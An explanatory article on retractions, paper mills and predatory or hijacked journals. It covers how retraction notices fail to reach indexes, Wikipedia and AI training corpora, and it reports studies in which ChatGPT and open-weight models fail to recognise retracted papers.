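# Retracted papers, paper mills and predatory journals in what AI models know

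## What retractions, paper mills and predatory journals are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from scientific papers, and many also search the literature when they answer a question. Some of those papers are unreliable. Journals have withdrawn some, businesses fabricated others for sale, and others appeared in journals that never checked them. An answer based on such a paper can look exactly like one based on a sound paper.

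In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal describe asking ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT named one study as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. The food researcher Brian Wansink and a co-author had published the study in the *Journal of Sensory Studies* in 2002. The journal's *Retraction Statement* (2017) gives its title as "Sensory suggestiveness and labeling: Do soy labels bias taste?" Of the study's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. The post also describes a second case, from immunology.

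Two exchanges are too few to show how often this happens. The soy example is also less serious than it looks. The journal withdrew the study for "major overlap" with a paper Wansink had published two years earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *First retraction appears for embattled food researcher Brian Wansink*. Duplication is a good reason to retract a paper, but it isn't evidence against the finding that soy labels affect taste.

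### Peer review and retraction

Journals normally put a paper through peer review before publishing it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who ask for changes and advise the editor to accept or reject it. The reviewers are usually unpaid and work only from the manuscript. They seldom repeat an experiment, so they catch a weak argument far more easily than an invented measurement.

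When problems are found in a published paper, many journals consult guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers, which revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out the criteria for corrections, retractions and expressions of concern. A correction is appropriate for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct. A retraction, the formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, requires clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct such as plagiarism or rigged peer review. An expression of concern is appropriate when doubts are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, or when the authors' institution is still investigating or has declined to. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines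 address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that editors should issue one if resolving the case will take several months. The case may end in a retraction, a correction or no change, and some expressions of concern stay in place permanently.

COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the most significant reason for the revision was systematic abuse of peer review, including paper mills. The new text lists paper mills, fake reviewers, fictitious authors and undisclosed use of AI as grounds for retraction. Publishers who retract in bulk should now state in each notice that the paper belongs to a group with the same problem. Such a group sometimes includes papers by honest authors, and COPE recommends that editors offer them a fresh review before the notices appear.

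*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) counted the reasons on record in the Retraction Watch Database, the largest public list of retractions. Across the ten publishers the commonest were:

- problems with the results or conclusions (39.2% of retractions)
- the involvement of a third party, meaning someone other than the authors and the journal (36.0%)
- plagiarism (30.8%)
- concerns about the data (25.5%)
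- concerns about the peer review (22.7%)

The shares add up to more than 100% because one retraction can have several reasons. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI instead sorted the retractions of 2025 by the most serious problem in each. The largest categories were compromised peer review or paper mills at 43%, citation manipulation (padding reference lists to inflate somebody's citation counts) at 23%, and manipulated images or data at 15%. MDPI has an interest in how these results look, and it concedes that the sorting depends to some extent on who does it.

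The reason for a retraction matters to a reader because a claim based on invented data has lost its support, while a plagiarised result may still be true. A reader cannot tell which of these happened from the word "retracted" alone.

### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or low-quality manuscripts and sells authorship on them. Its customers are researchers and doctors whose degree, job or promotion depends on how much they publish. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting other people write their papers, or writing papers for others, which is a very high share even for such a broad question.

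Mills have to produce papers cheaply, so they seem to write from templates. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes stock sentences in which only the specialist terms vary, so the same text can be reused for a new study by swapping one gene or cancer for another. Mills add invented data and recycled images. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers through duplicated images and found that papers sharing images clustered at the same few publishers at around the same time, as would be expected if they were produced in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers.

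A mill may then sell a finished manuscript to an existing team or sell author positions one by one, before or after a journal accepts the paper, according to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*. *How to fight fake papers* explains that the price depends on the position in the author list and on the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. *Fake publications in biomedical science* gives a range of $1,000 to $25,000, depending on the services ordered, while an April 2026 Retraction Watch headline put the price of a first-author position at $56 to $5,600. The buyers may never have met. Investigators traced 450 papers to a single mill, with more than 800 authors from 300 universities. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* notes that author positions are also sold on genuine papers, whose researchers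 did the work in good faith.

Getting the manuscript published is the harder part. Editors reject most mill papers, according to *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors*. Some get past careless reviewers. Others go to reviewers the authors suggested, who may be members of the mill using made-up e-mail addresses to send favourable reports. Mills also bribe editors by paying them for each paper and promising citations to their journals. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports at least 12 such cases.

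Twelve is a small number, and the statistical evidence from Richardson and colleagues is stronger. They examined PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE later retracted. This does not prove that anyone took money, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these editors may belong to informal groups of colleagues that no company runs.

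Brokers connect the mills to the journals. One business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), has a website listing journals in which it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large index of journals that many universities rely on, later dropped a third of the Scopus-indexed titles on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexes. ARDA replaced dropped titles on its site with new ones. Some journals on its lists published articles outside their subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

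The largest known case is Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in January 2021. Mills got papers published through special issues, which are themed collections that guest editors usually assemble. In September 2022 the companies announced more than 500 retractions over rings of colluding reviewers, first reported by Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). In 2023 Hindawi retracted over 8,000 papers, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year on record, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Scancar and colleagues put the total at nearly 11,000 over two years, while ISSN's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* (2024) puts it at over 11,300. Wiley also closed 19 Hindawi journals. Chemistry World's *Nineteen journals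 shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* connected the closures to the mills, whereas ISSN describes them as part of merging Hindawi into Wiley's own list.

The blogger jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, points to public reports of obvious mill activity at Hindawi journals that predate any action by either company. The publisher warned in 2022 that shutting down a ring in one place can move it elsewhere. Taylor & Francis is now dealing with a similar problem at its journal *Bioengineered*, which retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

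### Predatory and hijacked journals

A paper mill has to deceive or corrupt a journal's review process. A predatory journal has little to corrupt, because it charges authors for publication without providing the peer review or editing it claims to provide. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher, Cobey et al., 2019) begins with a woman with breast cancer who had run out of standard treatments. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions, and both thought it offered real hope. Her son-in-law, who co-wrote *Predatory journals* with 34 others, saw that the article came from a predatory journal.

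A group of 43 people from ten countries met to agree on a definition of predatory journals and publishers. It took them 12 hours of discussion and several rounds of voting and revision. They defined them as journals and publishers that put their own interest ahead of scholarship, and that show it through false or misleading information, poor editorial practice, a lack of transparency or indiscriminate solicitation of authors. The group deliberately left out the quality of peer review, although readers want to know that most, because many legitimate journals also keep their reviews confidential and outsiders can't judge them.

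The word "predatory" has other problems. It implies that authors are victims, but some knowingly pay these journals to add a publication to their CVs. An honest journal with very little money can look much like a dishonest one. The lists also contradict each other. Grudniewicz and colleagues identify journals that the Directory of Open Access Journals had accepted as legitimate but that were also on one or both of the best-known lists of predatory journals. Any yes-or-no label will therefore misclassify some journals.

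A hijacked journal exploits a reputation that someone else built. Richardson and colleagues use the term for a once legitimate journal whose editorial process a paper mill now controls completely, and they suspect this of 17 of the 188 journals that ARDA has listed over the years. The term also covers cloned websites that copy a real journal's title and collect fees under it. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's public list, the Hijacked Journal Checker, had more than 450 entries. Checking a journal's title against a list of respectable journals does not help much, since the title may well be on it.

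### How large the problem is

The Retraction Watch Database held 64,457 records in June 2025. Scancar and colleagues found that these included corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements as well as retractions. Retraction Watch itself had counted over 64,000 retractions by April 2026 and over 68,000 by mid-November.

Estimates of the mills' total output are much larger and much less certain. Scancar and colleagues cite more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years, and a share of 3% of all papers in biology and medicine. According to CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover*, the 400,000 are papers with "strong similarities" to known mill products, so some of them presumably did not come from mills. The true number could also be far higher. Zimmer (2025), in The New York Times, reported an estimate from the team behind the Richardson study that mill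 papers may be 100 times as numerous as the 32,786 the team had identified. That would be over three million, about eight times the other estimate, and there is currently no good way to choose between them.

Richardson and colleagues found that the yearly number of suspected mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, retractions every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15 years. Over six years, those rates would multiply mill papers by 16, retractions by about 3.5 and the whole literature by about 1.3. The rate for mill papers is the least certain because people have been looking harder for them, which, as the researchers note, could raise the count even if fraud held steady. In a summary of the work, Richardson (2025) also acknowledges that the collection has definite biases across fields and time, and that there is no standard definition of a paper mill.

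The most important finding for AI is the low retraction rate among suspected mill papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of those the team could match to a large open index, and the team expects that only around a quarter of all suspected mill papers will ever be retracted. A system that screened out every retracted paper would still let most suspected mill papers through.

### How a paper reaches an AI answer

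One route is memory. Developers train a language model on a training corpus, an enormous body of text, by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers after each attempt. A study remains in the finished model mostly as a tendency to produce certain statements, not as a paper the model can look up. Every later article, press release or web page that repeats the finding strengthens that tendency. The retraction notice is a separate, usually short document that may not be in the corpus, and even if it is, the model has to have learned the connection between the notice and the study. Training also stops at some date, so a model answering from memory has no information about later retractions.

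The other route is retrieval, in which the product searches the web or a collection of papers and gives the model the passages it finds before the model writes its answer. Research assistants built to search and summarise scientific literature, such as Consensus, SciSpace and Elicit, work this way, and general chatbots do so for some questions. Retrieval can pick up a notice that a journal issued yesterday if the search returns the notice, or if the paper's entry carries a retraction mark that the product passes on. An old copy of the PDF on a university website may carry no mark. McIntosh and Agrawal do not say whether ChatGPT searched before it recommended the soy-label study, so either route could have produced that answer. A training cutoff is unlikely to explain it, since the journal had retracted the paper nine years earlier.

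## How a retraction is recorded and where the record fails to reach readers

ChatGPT recommended an immunology paper to McIntosh and Agrawal, calling it the "one authoritative citation" to use on the immune receptor TIGIT. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* published the paper in 2015 and retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. Of its 529 citations, 469 came before the retraction notice and 60 came after it.

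After a journal retracts a paper, news of the retraction has to get from the publisher to the indexes that people search, and then to anyone who has a copy. It can fail to reach either, and publishers often send it out late.

### The wait before the notice

Papers often stand for several years before they are retracted. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* gives each publisher's median time from publication to retraction, from 41 days at IEEE, the engineering society, to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLOS. Elsevier's median is 558 days and Wiley's is 940. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found a median of 21.3 months for 1,330 retracted clinical trials. A quarter of those trials took about seven and a half years or longer to be retracted.

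A short median doesn't necessarily mean a more careful publisher. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions are of conference papers, and a publisher that searches its old journals for fraud will lengthen its own median. The figures also combine the time before anyone noticed a problem with the time the journal took to act. For the latter, Xu and colleagues cite an estimated median of 22.1 months from a submitted concern to the first correction.

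In the meantime the paper usually carries no warning. A journal can publish an expression of concern, but publishers differ widely in how often they do this. Expressions of concern make up 27.3% of SAGE's entries in the Retraction Watch Database, while IEEE has one expression of concern and 10,094 retractions.

### The notice and the marked paper

When the journal does act, it publishes a retraction notice. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* sets out what should happen next. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body that writes standards for publishers and libraries, approved this recommended practice in June 2024. The CREC working group included staff from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Crossref and Retraction Watch.

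Under CREC, the notice should be free to read and should give the reason where possible. The publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, with the colon, so that readers don't confuse a retracted paper with one whose title uses the word "retracted" in another sense. It should also watermark the PDF, print the date of retraction on the first page, and link the paper and the notice to each other.

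Bakker, Reardon and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health*, found no retraction notice that met all their criteria for completeness. Their sample was 441 retractions, according to Library Learning Space (2024). According to Bakker's 2025 slides, *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, 13% of web pages, 50% of database records and 57% of PDFs had no retraction mark.

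The PDF figure is the most worrying, because the PDF is what people download, e-mail and store. NISO notes that some publishers also take down the web version of a retracted paper and leave the PDF up. Readers then get only the PDF, which is less likely to be marked as retracted.

Even a paper that is clearly marked as retracted can have an uninformative notice. The Retraction Watch Database has 9,526 IEEE retractions tagged as giving little or no information about the cause. A publisher may also need a university's consent before it can mention a finding of misconduct, so there may have been misconduct even if the notice doesn't mention it.

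CREC is voluntary. In June 2025 Bakker, who co-chaired the working group, reported that a standing committee was collecting feedback and trying to get more organisations to adopt it.

### From the publisher to Crossref

Many readers find papers through an index and never see the publisher's page. Indexes depend on metadata, the structured description that accompanies each paper. Crossref registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers attach to papers and holds the papers' metadata. After a retraction, the publisher should register the notice with Crossref and state which DOI it retracts. Any index that uses Crossref's data can then update its record without anyone reading the notice.

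For a long time, publishers mostly didn't register retractions with Crossref. Its members had registered just under 14,000 by September 2023, according to Science Editor (2024). The Retraction Watch Database, which its staff compile partly by hand, had 43,000. Together the two held about 50,000 after allowing for overlap, so the publishers' own metadata lacked roughly 70% of known retractions. Some publishers that did register retractions made mistakes, such as giving the notice the same DOI as the paper or deleting the paper's record instead of updating it.

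On 12 September 2023 Crossref (2023) announced that it had acquired the Retraction Watch Database and made it public. Crossref initially paid $175,000 and agreed to pay Retraction Watch $120,000 a year, rising by 5% annually, to keep the database up to date. The Retraction Watch blog stayed independent. Crossref also planned to add the data to its main programming interface, so that software could get the publisher's metadata and the Retraction Watch entry from the same place. The initial five-year contract comes up for renewal in 2028.

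Crossref owns the Retraction Watch database, but its own metadata still does not match it. The consultancy Tesseract Academy counted 1,798 papers that Retraction Watch lists as retracted but that have no retraction mark in Crossref's metadata. It also found 20,458 items that are marked as retracted in Crossref's metadata but that Retraction Watch does not list as retracted.

### How well the databases agree

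PubMed, the free US index of biomedical papers, labels a retracted paper "Retracted Publication", and so does Web of Science, a subscription index that covers most fields. Both rely on metadata from publishers, according to *Retracted publications in medical journals*, so if a publisher omits a retraction, both indexes can miss it.

In *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, Sebo and Sebo (2025) tested how many retracted medical papers each source turned up. Retraction Watch had 92.8% of them, PubMed 86.3% and Web of Science 83.6%. PubMed's share ranged from 52% to 97% across disciplines, so a PubMed search that works well in one specialty may miss nearly half the retractions in another.

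The details in Retraction Watch's records were less accurate. *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions* (2025), a companion study of 35 retracted papers by the same researchers, found at least one error in 16 Retraction Watch records, compared with one record in Web of Science and none in PubMed. Seven of the errors were in the year of publication, which doesn't affect a lookup by DOI but can cause a lookup by title and year to fail.

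*Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest figures, comparing Crossref, Retraction Watch, Web of Science and Scopus. It found 49,924 items listed as retracted in at least one source, and for 10,512 of them (21%) another source had no retraction mark. Scopus lacked the mark for 32% of the retracted items it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%. The Crossref figure is hard to reconcile with Crossref's own count from the same year, presumably because the two define a marked item differently.

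The 21% probably overstates the number of retracted papers that databases miss. When Schneider and colleagues examined 201 of the items by hand, 59 were retraction notices that a database had listed as retracted papers. Still, *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items and again found low agreement.

Reference managers, the programs researchers use to store papers and format citations, often fail to identify retracted papers. In a comparison presented at the Peer Review Congress, EndNote and Zotero rarely identified more than 64% of the retracted items, and no single method found them all.

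### Copies held elsewhere

A paper often exists in several places besides the publisher's site. The authors may have posted a preprint, a version from before peer review, and their university may keep the accepted manuscript in a repository. NISO's CREC recommendations are weakest for these copies. NISO recommends that publishers send a machine-readable alert to the databases and archives they sent the paper to, but asks them only to consider whether notifying preprint servers and repositories is appropriate. The server or repository then decides what to do.

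The difference arises because a publisher often doesn't know where the other copies are. NISO suggests that authors inform the sites where they posted their work, but authors have little reason to do so after a journal retracts their paper for fraud. Nobody can recall the PDFs that people have already saved.

### Citations after the retraction

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often researchers go on citing retracted work. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from the Retraction Watch Database, all retracted at least two years earlier, and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of the scientific literature. OpenAlex had 397 of them, and 212 of those (53%) were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Gracia also counted about 12,200 retracted papers in one training corpus.

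OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so the information was available to anyone who looked for nearly all of them. This figure may slightly overstate OpenAlex's coverage, because the sample came from a public list that OpenAlex can also use. But it suggests that the main obstacle now is getting people to check, at least for retractions that are a few years old.

The 53% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the median paper in the sample had one late citation and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210. Some late citations are legitimate, such as those in articles about misconduct. Gracia used an AI model to try to find out how many in a sample relied on the retracted results, but the attempt failed its own quality check, mainly because publishers' sites blocked the model. Of the 24 citations Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on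 the findings. Twenty-four citations are too few to give a rate, although Bakker puts the share of citations that acknowledge a retraction at only about 5%.

### Wikipedia

A Wikipedia article can spread a retracted finding to far more people than the paper reached, and developers train language models on Wikipedia. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers through the full editing history of the 900 English-language articles that cited them.

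In 28.4% of cases, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. In another 51.5%, editors cited the paper before it was retracted, and in the remaining 20.1% they cited it afterward without any warning in the text. Shi and colleagues suspect that some of these late citations came from old PDFs or from reference lists that editors copied without opening the paper.

The last two groups contain 845 citations that needed correction. By October 2024 editors had removed 54.9% of them and added a warning in the text to 12.2%, which left 32.9% uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited in the article. Corrections took longer in the health sciences (a median of 1,846 days) and the life sciences (2,720 days), where readers are more likely to act on a wrong answer, than in the physical sciences (228 days).

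For these figures, Shi and colleagues did not count warnings that appear only in the reference list, which is where RetractionBot, a program that looks for retracted papers on Wikipedia, puts its warnings. The bot's flags still seem to help, since at any given moment editors were 2.34 times as likely to correct a flagged citation as an unflagged one. The number of people who had edited an article made no measurable difference. Editors were slower to correct references to papers with many academic citations, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge a well-known source.

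### Reviews and guidelines

Doctors usually rely on systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a question, rather than on a single trial. They often also rely on a meta-analysis, which combines the trials' results into one estimate. Committees use the reviews to write clinical guidelines.

In the VITALITY study, published in the *BMJ*, Xu and colleagues searched 82,398 citations of 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of the trials in a meta-analysis. Of these reviews, 324 (38.3%) came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a check before publication could have caught most of those cases. The other 523 came out before any of their trials had been retracted.

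The team then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of them and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%, while 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. One comparison of two anti-nausea drugs lost 16 of its 19 trials.

Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can shift the result, so some of this change would happen with sound trials too. The study's figures are consistent with this, since the direction of the effect changed about as often when the journal had retracted the trial for reasons unrelated to its data (8.0%) as when the data were the problem (8.5%). The percentages therefore measure how much the reviews depended on retracted trials, which is not quite the same as how wrong the reviews were.

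Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews whose conclusions changed substantially and found 157 guideline documents that drew on them. The recommendations in those documents were not necessarily wrong. For example, a guideline on nausea after surgery cited an affected review but did not use the affected result. The search will also have missed some guidelines, because it covered only those in English and left out those that cited a retracted trial directly.

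A clinical guideline may rely on a retracted trial without citing it. The retraction notice is attached to the trial, but the trial's numbers are included in a systematic review's combined estimate, and the guideline may cite only the review. Checking the guideline's references, by hand or automatically, won't reveal the problem, because the review itself hasn't been retracted. The same is true of a Wikipedia article that cites the review. These readers would learn of the retraction only if the review's authors corrected the review, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

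## Retracted papers in training data and in what models remember

A company that trains a language model copies millions of scientific papers without anyone reading each one. The training data includes the fact that a paper was retracted only if the copy is marked as retracted, or if the data also includes a notice, news story or other text about the retraction. The company could also check its papers against the Retraction Watch Database and remove or label the retracted ones.

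### How papers get into training data

Nearly all large training corpora include scientific text, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes an openly licensed corpus. *Common Corpus* (2025) attributes the popularity of scientific text to its effect on models' ability to reason. Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so anyone who wants to find out whether a model was trained on a particular paper has to look at the few open corpora. Some of the best documented come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that releases its Olmo models together with their training data.

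Ai2's older corpora got their papers from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for research. Semantic Scholar collects papers from publishers, from archives such as PubMed and from the open web, so it often has several copies of the same paper. It groups copies that share a DOI or have similar titles. To build the research corpus described in *S2ORC* (2019), Ai2 kept the best metadata and the best text from each group. A retraction mark can be lost at this step if Ai2 keeps an unmarked copy.

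Ai2 used this corpus to make peS2o, a collection of about 40 million papers cleaned and formatted for training. *Dolma* (2024) describes a much larger Ai2 corpus of web pages, code, books and papers, and reports that the team used peS2o "as-is". peS2o later supplied 38.8 million documents for the OLMo 2 models, about 1.5% of their main training text, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Those documents average about 1,300 words, much shorter than a normal paper, so peS2o must contain only the abstracts of many papers. An abstract is enough to pass on a false finding, because it states the conclusion.

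Papers also reach a corpus as ordinary web pages. In Dolma, the websites of Nature and the publisher Frontiers contribute more text than any other site except Google Patents. Publishers sell papers to AI companies too. The Scholarly Kitchen's *make attribution mandatory in ai licensing* (2024) describes a $23 million deal that Wiley announced in June 2024 to supply an unnamed technology company with content for training generative AI. Licensed papers should at least arrive with the publisher's retraction marks, though not for papers retracted after delivery.

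For Olmo 3, Ai2 replaced peS2o with a much larger collection. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a crawler that gathered 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites and paper repositories, up to December 2024. Ai2 then removed non-English documents, spam, files that its software could not read properly, documents with private information, and those that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. About 108 million remained. They supplied 13.6% of the main training text, so academic documents have a far larger share in Olmo 3 than in OLMo 2. None of the filters that *Olmo 3* lists checks whether a journal has retracted a paper.

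The switch to PDFs probably makes retractions harder to see, since 57% of the retracted PDFs in Bakker's sample had no retraction mark. Ai2 also removed near-duplicates, defined as documents with at least 75% similar text. A retraction watermark barely changes a PDF's text, so normally only one version would remain, and it might be the unmarked one. The Wikipedia copy in the Olmo 3 data dates from March 2023, 21 months before the PDF collection ends, so it lacks any retraction warnings that editors have added since.

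### Counting the retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia counted the retracted papers in version 2 of peS2o and believes this is the first such count for a named training corpus. The search covered 38,422 papers from the Retraction Watch Database, all retracted before December 2022. Gracia looked in peS2o for documents with the same title and year, using only papers with a unique title of at least 30 characters because short or shared titles would produce false matches.

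The search returned 12,651 matches. Gracia had decided beforehand to check a sample of 30, and only 25 were correct, too few to pass. Gracia kept the same matching rule and measured its accuracy on 150 new matches, of which 145 were correct. At that rate, the matches include about 12,229 retracted papers, with a margin of error from 11,694 to 12,470. Pooling the two samples would lower the estimate only to about 11,950, so the failed check makes little difference.

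Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, did the checking, and no person reviewed these matches. Gracia also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company developing the measuring method. These are weaknesses, but comparing titles is one of the easier tasks for an AI model, and Gracia has published the scripts and readings so that others can repeat the count.

The true number is probably higher. The search will have missed retracted papers whose titles peS2o records slightly differently, and the accuracy check measured only how many matches were wrong, so it can't show how many papers were missed. The cut-off date also excludes Hindawi's mass retractions of 2023, which involved open-access papers of the kind peS2o collects.

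About one in three of the retracted papers that Gracia searched for was in the corpus. The share was 48% (8,831 of 18,553) in health and biology and under a fifth in all other fields combined. Most of this gap is probably because biomedical papers are more often free to read, through archives such as PubMed Central. The corpus has the most retracted papers in the field where bad information can do the most harm.

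Retracted papers make up roughly one in 3,000 documents in peS2o. This hardly matters for a broad question, because thousands of sound papers bear on the answer. But a narrow question, such as one about a particular gene in one cancer, may have only a handful of relevant papers, so a single retracted paper could make up much of what the model learned about it.

Gracia also searched peS2o for any mention of each retraction and found none for 115 of the 145 correctly matched papers (79%). Given the sample size, the true share could be between 72% and 85%. Only 3 of 3,001 documents had a reference list, so peS2o has hardly any of the "RETRACTED:" labels that careful authors put before the title when they cite a retracted paper. But the 79% applies only to peS2o, and a model trained on peS2o also learns from web pages, some of which report retractions.

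The retraction notices for the 12,651 matches give these reasons, sometimes more than one per paper:

- errors or unreliable results (27%)
- a paper mill or manipulated peer review (22%)
- duplicated or manipulated images (17%)
- plagiarism (11%)
- duplicate publication (10%)
- falsified or fabricated data (7%)

Gracia added this breakdown after the main results were in. A model may not have learned anything false from the papers retracted for plagiarism or duplication. The paper-mill share would presumably be larger if the count included 2023.

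Models trained on peS2o don't necessarily repeat the retracted findings. Gracia looked for such an effect only in EU law, where a model trained on uncorrected legal texts was no more likely than its base model to prefer the uncorrected version.

### What ChatGPT wrote about famous retracted papers

Researchers can also test the finished model. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* They chose papers with heavy coverage in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because they reasoned that a model is most likely to have learned of a retraction if many people wrote about it. Journals had retracted 173 of the 217 papers in the final set, and most of the others had a correction, an expression of concern or serious public criticism.

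In September 2024 the team gave GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT, the title and abstract of each paper and asked it to grade the research on the four-star scale the UK uses to assess its universities' research. Because the grades varied between attempts, the team asked 30 times per paper, through OpenAI's programming interface and without web search. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or correction, and 73% of the papers had an average score between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

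The model's October 2023 training cutoff explains very little, because only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious criticism after that date.

One objection to this test is that the team asked about quality, not retraction. A human reviewer would surely mention that a journal had withdrawn the paper, but a model might apply only the grading criteria it was given and leave out a retraction it could have reported if asked. Thelwall and colleagues themselves call the test indirect.

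Two papers were accidentally entered with the text of their retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So the model could still give very low grades when asked about quality if the prompt contained the notice. This is weak evidence, though, because a text with no research in it would presumably get a low grade anyway. The grades of the other papers show little sign of hidden knowledge. The model criticized the 27 lowest-scoring papers for weak methods, lack of novelty or being reviews, and its reports referred to a controversy in only five cases.

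Thelwall extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and the team then asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true. The claims ranged from "Green coffee extract reduces obesity" to detailed statements about brain injury in newborn animals.

ChatGPT called the claim true or probably true in 43.8% of the 610 answers, consistent with research in 9.5% and partly true in 13.0%. It called a claim false in only seven answers. For 12 of the 61 claims, it answered that the claim was true all ten times. One claim identifies *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the paper was retracted in 2012, 11 years before the model's training data ended. Thelwall and colleagues use this claim to show that ChatGPT can express certainty about a false claim.

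Other studies may support some of the claims, so the two-thirds of answers that were favourable were not necessarily all wrong. The team did not ask about a matching set of claims from sound papers, so the results don't show whether the model treated retracted claims differently. Most encouragingly, the model doubted five of the claims every time. Three were about COVID-19 (on ivermectin, face masks and vaccination) and the other two were about other health topics. The model may have learned from the many articles debunking the COVID-19 claims, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful with them.

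### Asking directly about retraction

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked models whether a journal had retracted each paper, so the objection to the quality test no longer applies. Thelwall used 161 of the same famous papers, all retracted before October 2023, and three models with training data that ran to mid-2024 or later: GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an internet connection, so they could only answer from memory.

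GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Gemma 3 recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%). Together, the three models recognised 36 (22%), so a user who asked all three would still have missed most of the retractions.

It is fair to ask whether these were anything more than lucky guesses. If each model had said "retracted" at random, at its own rate, the chance of all three picking the same paper would be 18% × 16% × 12%, or about one in 300. Over 161 papers that comes to 0.5 papers. The actual number was 14. Adding up the combinations that Thelwall reports gives the following pattern:

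| Models that called the paper retracted | Papers observed | Papers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
| Exactly two | 9 | 9.3 |
| Exactly one | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

The models' answers clearly depended on something they had in common. Thelwall attributes this to overlapping training data, with some retractions leaving a trace in all of the models. If so, the models do remember retractions, but only for a small group of papers.

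A model might also answer "retracted" because a paper's topic has a bad reputation, without any memory of what happened to that particular paper. All three models received the same abstracts, and some of the papers contain notorious claims. The models very rarely called papers retracted when Thelwall asked about thousands of ordinary ones, but few ordinary papers have notorious topics, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. A better test would compare the retracted papers with famous, heavily criticised papers that journals never retracted.

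The details in the models' answers also suggest they remembered little. Thelwall asked them for the reason for each retraction and the text of the notice as well. Their reasons were usually general and at least partly wrong, they often gave the wrong journal, and the volume number was almost always wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce. The notice refers to a misleading account of the materials, measurements and data processing, and to doubts about the electrical resistance data.

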